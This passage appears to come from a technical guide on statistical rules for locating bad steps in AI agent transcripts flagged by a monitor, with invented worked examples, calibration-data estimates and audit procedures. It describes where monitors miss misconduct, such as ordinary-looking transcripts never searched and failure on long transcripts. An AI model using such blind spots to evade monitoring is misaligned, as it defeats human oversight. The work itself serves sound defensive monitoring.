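The right rule for searching a transcript depends on what the company will do with the result. It may be about to withdraw an agent because of one transcript, it may want a weekly list of leads for its reviewers, or it may know that a task failed and want to find out where. Under all three rules, the company has to choose the monitor, the way it splits transcripts and the error limits before it sees any scores.

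### Rule one: a single transcript with serious consequences

This rule uses Meinshausen's thresholds. The company needs the transcript, clean calibration scores for each level of the tree, and a limit α, such as 5%, on the chance of any false accusation.

1. Compare the whole transcript's score with the scores of clean transcripts to get a conformal p-value. If it is above α, stop and report nothing.
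2. Test every chunk. Flag those with a p-value of at most α × (steps in the chunk) / (steps in the transcript).
3. Test every step of each flagged chunk. Flag those with a p-value of at most α / (steps in the transcript).
4. Report the outer nodes. If the smallest flagged segment on a branch is a chunk or the whole transcript, mark it as not localized.

When all the chunks are the same size, this is a Bonferroni correction within each level, which *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies* (2018) calls "depth-wise".

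The rule assumes that a clean segment's p-value is valid even when other parts of the transcript are bad. Under this assumption, the probability of reporting at least one clean segment as bad is at most α, whichever segments are bad. This guarantee does not hold if a bad step makes neighbouring clean segments look suspicious.

Usually an earlier flag drew attention to the transcript. If the company wants the 5% to hold among flagged transcripts, it should calibrate on clean transcripts that the same monitor flagged, which takes far more data.

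### Rule two: triage of many transcripts

To use TreeBH, the company needs a batch of m transcripts, clean calibration scores for each level, and a limit q on the average share of flags that are false.

1. Compute a p-value for every transcript and run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at level q. Call the number of flagged transcripts R.
2. In each flagged transcript, run the procedure on the chunks at level q × R/m.
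3. In each flagged chunk, run it on the steps at the level from the previous line multiplied by the share of that transcript's chunks that were flagged.
4. Report the outer nodes, grouped by transcript.

The p-values must be valid at every level and positively dependent across the batch, in the sense described earlier for TreeBH. The rule then guarantees that at each level the expected share of false flags, averaged down the tree over the flagged transcripts, is at most q. This guarantee no longer holds once clean transcripts start to score higher than those in the calibration set, for instance because the company switched its agents to a new model.

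### Rule three: a confirmed failure

Here the company needs a transcript it knows has failed, n similar failures in which someone has marked the decisive error, a model that scores each step, and a target coverage such as 80%. Steps 2 to 4 below describe right filtering.

1. Use a separate set of labelled failures to see where errors usually fall. Choose right filtering if they come early, left filtering if they come late and two-way filtering if they come in the middle.
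2. In each of the n calibration failures, add up the step scores from the start to the marked step and divide by the transcript's length. If the marked step is the last one, the score is infinite.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up.
4. In the new transcript, report the longest opening run of steps whose score stays at or below the threshold.

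If the new failure is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the reported run contains its decisive error with at least the chosen probability. The guarantee does not hold if the transcript has no decisive error, for example because the "failure" was a false alarm. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing the direction from the calibration data itself. This is simpler, but the proof assumes the method was fixed in advance, so using a separate set is safer.

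The rule reports a span of consecutive steps because naming a single step is still unreliable. In *CatchBench*, eight language models each picked the marked step in only 33% to 45% of 126 failed runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems and found that faults often entered before the step that humans had marked as decisive. Right filtering handles this because a span that starts at step 1 and reaches the marked step includes every earlier step. Left filtering could cut off the step where the fault entered and still count as a success.

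### Rule two on 1,000 invented transcripts

Suppose a company's monitor reads 1,000 transcripts in a week, each with 80 steps divided into eight chunks of ten. Ten of the transcripts, labeled A to J, are bad. D contains two bad steps, in different chunks, and the other nine contain one each. The company sets q at 20% because its reviewers treat flags as leads. The transcripts, p-values, counts and reading times in this example are all invented, and only the thresholds follow from the rule. Assume for now that the company has enough calibration data to produce p-values as small as those used here.

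| Transcript (invented) | p-value of transcript | p-value of bad chunk | p-value of bad step | What the rule reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | the step |
| B | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | the step |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 | the step |
| D, first fault | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | the step |
| D, second fault | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | the chunk |
| E | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | the chunk |
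| F | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | the chunk |
| G | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | the transcript |
| H | 0.0018 | 0.003 | 0.002 | the transcript |
| I | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | nothing |
| J | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | nothing |

Two clean transcripts, K and L, also have low p-values (0.0006 and 0.0015). Chance alone would produce about two such values, since 990 × 0.002 ≈ 2.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 20% flags the ten transcripts with p-values of 0.002 or less: A to H, K and L. The level for their chunks is therefore 0.20 × 10/1,000 = 0.002. If only one chunk in a transcript is flagged, its p-value must be at most 0.002/8, or 0.00025. The monitor flags one chunk each in A, B, C, E and F, and two in D, where the second chunk's p-value can be as high as 0.0005. It also flags a clean chunk in K, with a p-value of 0.0002.

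When the monitor flags one chunk of eight, it tests the steps in that chunk at a level of 0.00025, and a lone step needs a p-value of 0.000025 or less to be flagged. Both thresholds are twice as high in D because the monitor flagged two chunks, and D's first bad step is flagged only for that reason. E's bad step looks almost as suspicious but misses the threshold, so the reviewer gets the whole chunk of ten steps. In K, a harmless step has a p-value of 0.00002, so the monitor wrongly flags it.

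The monitor runs 1,160 tests: 1,000 on transcripts, 80 on chunks and 80 on steps. Of the 11 bad steps, it identifies four exactly, narrows three down to a chunk, and narrows two down only to a transcript. It misses the other two, which are in transcripts I and J. The miss in J is more worrying because the bad step would have been obvious to anyone who looked at it, but the transcript as a whole seemed ordinary, so the monitor never searched inside it.

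One of the five accused steps (20%) is innocent. The selective error that TreeBH limits is 10% at this level, because it averages over all ten flagged transcripts and counts the five without an accused step as error-free. So a company can't treat q as a limit on the share of accused steps that are innocent.

### Naive zooming on the same transcripts

A naive monitor might flag every transcript with a p-value of 0.01 or less, then test chunks and steps at 5% without correction. On the same invented data, it flags all nine bad transcripts (A to I) and ten clean ones. It finds every bad chunk in A to I.

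Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of clean segments whose parent is bad, and 15% of those whose parent is clean but was itself wrongly flagged. The second rate is higher because text that misled the monitor once can mislead it again. Both rates are invented. The monitor then flags about 15 clean chunks and 27 clean steps. Suppose also that every chunk it opens produces at least one accused step.

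We assume a reviewer takes 20 minutes to check an accused step, 40 minutes for a flagged chunk with no accused step, and two hours for a flagged transcript with no flagged chunk.

| Invented results | Rule two | Naive zooming |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged | 8 bad, 2 clean | 9 bad, 10 clean |
| Chunks flagged | 7 bad, 1 clean | 10 bad, 15 clean |
| Steps accused | 4 bad, 1 clean | 10 bad, 27 clean |
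| Bad steps a careful reviewer would reach | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Reading time | 9 h 40 min | 12 h 20 min |

Rule two has a limited advantage over naive zooming: four of its five accusations are right, compared with ten of 37. That matters a lot if reviewers close a case after the first false lead, and much less if they check everything. But naive zooming finds one more bad step and takes less than three extra hours. Six of rule two's hours go to the three transcripts it couldn't localize, one of which is clean.

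The comparison changes when bad transcripts are rarer. Suppose only A is bad and B to J are clean and unremarkable. Naive zooming still opens the ten clean transcripts, which contain about 18 of its false accusations, so reviewers spend more than six hours finding one bad step. Rule two flags only A, but its thresholds are now so strict that it reports A's chunk instead of the step, and the reviewer needs 40 minutes. A company that expects one bad transcript in 100 could reasonably choose either method, but at one in 1,000 rule two is clearly better.

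### How much calibration data each rule needs

Because n clean scores can't give a conformal p-value below 1/(n + 1), a segment that has to reach a cutoff c needs

n ≥ 1/c − 1.

A lone chunk among eight has a cutoff of 0.00025 at level 0.002, so n must be at least 3,999. A lone step among ten has a cutoff of 0.00005 at level 0.0005, so n must be at least 19,999. The table applies the same formula to all the rules, using the invented 80-step transcripts.

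| Rule | What it has to flag | Cutoff | Calibration items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 5% | Transcript | 0.05 | 19 |
| One, at 5% | Chunk | 0.00625 | 159 |
| One, at 5% | Step | 0.000625 | 1,599 |
| Two, at 20% | Transcript, with ten flagged | 0.002 | 499 |
| Two, at 20% | Lone chunk | 0.00025 | 3,999 |
| Two, at 20% | Lone step, two chunks flagged | 0.00005 | 19,999 |
| Two, at 20% | Lone step, one chunk flagged | 0.000025 | 39,999 |
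| Three, 80% coverage | – | – | 4 failures |
| Three, 95% coverage | – | – | 19 failures |

At these minimum sizes, a step can reach its cutoff only by outscoring every clean step in the set. If the company takes one step per transcript so that the scores are independent, reviewers who read 50 transcripts a week would need about 15 years to label 39,999. Rule one takes just as much work if the 5% has to hold among flagged transcripts, because it then needs 1,599 false flags, and a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate produces that many from about 160,000 clean transcripts.

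With only four labelled failures, rule three's actual coverage varies by about 16 percentage points from one calibration set to another, even though the rule appears to demand little.

A small calibration set also raises the minimum number of items rule two can flag. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, explains that with k clean scores the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure must select either nothing or at least m/(q(k + 1)) items. With 499 clean transcripts, the monitor in the example must flag either none or at least ten. With 199, the minimum rises to 25, and since only ten are bad, at least 15 of the flags would be false. The FDR limit still holds, so the monitor would flag nothing in at least two thirds of such batches, however good its scores were. Choi calculates that with a 10% limit and a large pool in which 1% of items are worth finding, even a perfect score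 needs at least 900 clean calibration items to find nearly all of that 1%.

### Reducing the amount of data

The easiest way to get clean scores is to use ordinary, unlabelled traffic. In the example, 11 of 80,000 steps are bad, so 40,000 steps drawn at random from similar traffic would include five or six bad ones. These would probably have the highest scores, so a new step that looked just as suspicious might get a p-value of 0.00015, six times the cutoff. Having people check the 50 highest-scoring items, a remedy that Bashari, Sesia and Romano tested on images, should help here too. It would cut labelling from 15 years to a few days, though the monitor would still have to read 40,000 transcripts. This also assumes that reviewers recognise the bad steps among those 50.

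Pooling scores from different tasks, teams or months also saves data, but it assumes that clean steps score alike in all of them. A mismatch matters more as the pool grows. For a single Benjamini-Hochberg test with k calibration items, Choi shows that a mismatch multiplies the FDR limit by at most 1 + (k + 1)ε, where ε is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any set of scores. If ε is 0.0001, the limit rises by 10% with 999 calibration items. With 39,999 items it could be five times as high, because each p-value then depends on much rarer scores. In one worst-case construction, 1.5% of the clean candidates had unusually high scores, and a nominal 10% FDR became at least 82%. Choi also derives a correction that makes pooling with unrepresentative data safe, but it selects only items that a representative sample alone would also have selected.

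A company could also fit a curve to the scores it has and extend it beyond the highest one. If it fits a normal curve to a few hundred clean scores, a score 4.1 standard deviations above average gets a p-value of about 0.00002, which is low enough to accuse a single step. But if the scores actually follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail, the correct p-value is about 0.0016, nearly 80 times higher. Curves designed for extreme values, such as the generalized Pareto distribution, are more flexible, but they also require a guess about scores that nobody has observed. Legitimate mass deletions are the kind of rare clean step that would make that guess wrong. This is probably the worst option for rule one, where an accusation has serious consequences.

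Randomized p-values avoid the 1/(n + 1) floor without any assumption about the tail. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, spread each p-value evenly over the gap below it. They prove that this keeps the FDR within its limit if every test gets its own random draw and the clean scores are exchangeable. But if a step outscores all of 3,999 clean steps, its p-value becomes a random number between 0 and 0.00025. The company catches this blatant step only when that number is below 0.000025, which happens 10% of the time. Giving the smallest draws to the most suspicious items raised the FDR in Deng and Fu's simulations from about 2.5% to more than 30%, against a limit of 5%. They conclude that randomization doesn't generally replace a larger calibration set.

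E-values can help only if they come from a model of how clean and bad steps score. The counterpart of a p-value of 0.000025 is an e-value of 40,000. In the earlier example, where each high score multiplied the evidence by four, reaching 40,000 would take eight high scores in a row for the same step. Those eight readings would have to be independent, and repeated readings of the same text by the same model aren't. Converting a conformal p-value into an e-value weakens the evidence, since a common formula turns 0.000025 into an e-value of only 100.

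Removing the chunks and putting all 80 steps directly under the transcript doesn't make a lone step easier to report, because it still needs a p-value of 0.002/80, or 0.000025. The company needs less clean data if it tests only the upper levels of the tree, which Bogomolov and colleagues note TreeBH allows. It needs 3,999 clean chunks if it reports nothing smaller than a chunk, or 499 clean transcripts if it reports only transcripts. In the second case, the monitor's step scores can still show the reviewer where to start reading, but without any guarantee.

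Most companies would do better to calibrate on the highest step score in each clean transcript, as E-valuator does with its running statistic. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares this approach with a Bonferroni correction across steps, using a detector that monitors an image generator for signs of reproducing its training data. With 80 steps and a 5% false-alarm limit, the Bonferroni correction needs 1,599 clean runs, while calibrating on the highest score needs 19.

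Under rule two, the company would accuse a step in a flagged transcript if it outscored the highest step in every one of 499 clean transcripts. Those transcripts contain 39,920 steps, so the standard of evidence is about as strict as before. The rule reduces labeling by using every step in each transcript. Reviewers could label 499 transcripts in about ten weeks, and the same set would work for the transcript test. In partly bad transcripts, the rule limits false accusations only if the clean steps, as a group, score just as they would in a wholly clean transcript. It also requires different transcripts to be independent, which is only approximately true when they share a calibration set.

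### Testing a rule before using it

The simplest test is to run the whole rule on clean transcripts that weren't used in calibration. If rule one flags nothing in any of 59 such transcripts, the company can be 95% confident that the rule's error rate on clean transcripts is below 5%. Rule two has to be tested on whole batches. At q = 20%, it should flag nothing in at least four out of five clean batches, and the company can be 95% confident that it meets this standard if it flags nothing in 14 clean batches in a row.

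The clean transcripts should be as varied as real work. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, set a monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent does only its main task. The agent had six main tasks, with estimated times from two minutes to four hours. A threshold based on so few tasks may not hold for a new task, however many times the agent repeats each of the six.

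A monitor's performance on long transcripts should be checked separately. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened the transcripts of an agent that makes bank transfers and found that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. Calibrating separately for long transcripts would keep the false alarm rate correct, but the monitor would still be useless on them.

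Next, the company plants known bad steps in ordinary transcripts and follows each one through the rule. With 100 planted steps and a detection rate around 70%, the estimated rate is accurate to within about nine percentage points. Recording the level at which each missed step was lost is useful, because a looser threshold for steps wouldn't have recovered J. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It adds that these figures are meaningful only if the attacks resemble real ones.

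The company can also use the planted transcripts to test whether a bad step raises the scores of its clean neighbours, by scoring a transcript's 79 clean steps before and after planting the bad step. If their scores rise, scoring steps with less surrounding text might fix this, though it would probably catch fewer bad steps.

### Published tests

No published study appears to have tested Meinshausen's thresholds or TreeBH on an AI monitor, and the closest work measures other things. Sadhuka and colleagues tested alarms on whole transcripts, not whether an alarm pointed to the right step, and Feng and colleagues tested only transcripts that had failed. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) bounds the chance of any error in a fixed chain of predictions, which it distinguishes from the family-wise error rate across many hypotheses.

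The most relevant evidence comes from *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), in which language models looked for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. Five ordinary search methods, which relied on the searching model's own judgment, had FDRs between 0.4 and 1. The researchers then used half of each method's queries to test its proposals and applied an e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with an FDR limit of 0.1. On average, this lowered the FDR to about the limit but lost 36% of the true discoveries. On some tasks the FDR still exceeded 0.1.

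The paper that introduced DISCO checked whether each discovery was real by trying to reproduce it with 100 new queries. DISCO adapts to the number of hypotheses it ends up testing, and it found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

These experiments show that most of an AI model's unchecked findings can be wrong, and that a statistical filter can fix this with acceptable drawbacks. But the researchers tested a flat list of hypotheses and could always query the model again for new evidence. A monitor that narrows its search within a flagged transcript usually has only that transcript as evidence.

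### Audits and recalibration

Once a rule is in use, the company learns about false alarms from its reviewers but doesn't learn about misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts can reveal that a monitor has failed badly, but it gives little information about rare misses. In the invented run, two of the 990 unflagged transcripts are bad, so a reviewer who reads 50 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. If all 50 are clean, the company can rule out only a bad rate above about 6% among unflagged transcripts.

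Reading the transcripts that just missed the threshold finds more. In the example, only nine unflagged transcripts have p-values of 0.01 or less, and one of them is transcript I. Finding J would require a different kind of audit, in which the monitor scores every step of some randomly chosen unflagged transcripts. That takes computation but hardly any reading time.

Drift checks can use the p-values the monitor already produces. As long as nearly all transcripts are clean, about 50 in 1,000 should have a p-value of 0.05 or less, give or take seven. The company should also count the very low p-values. If 1.5% of clean transcripts start to get the highest scores, the number below 0.05 rises only from 50 to 64, which could be chance. But the number below 0.005 rises from five to about 20, too much to be chance. Either a harmless change or more real misconduct could cause that rise, so someone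 has to read a sample of those 20 transcripts before anyone changes a threshold.

The random audits also provide data for recalibration. Choi shows that a random labelled sample of the current population supports valid testing even if none of the older calibration data still represent that population. The company has to fix the sample's size in advance and exclude those transcripts from the batch it tests. It should also exclude from the calibration set any transcripts it chose to audit because they scored just below the threshold, since their high scores would make every later p-value too large. At 50 audits a week, a company that changes its agent's model needs about ten weeks to collect 499 new clean transcripts. Until then, it has to use a smaller set and flag less, or keep the old set and treat its error limits as estimates.
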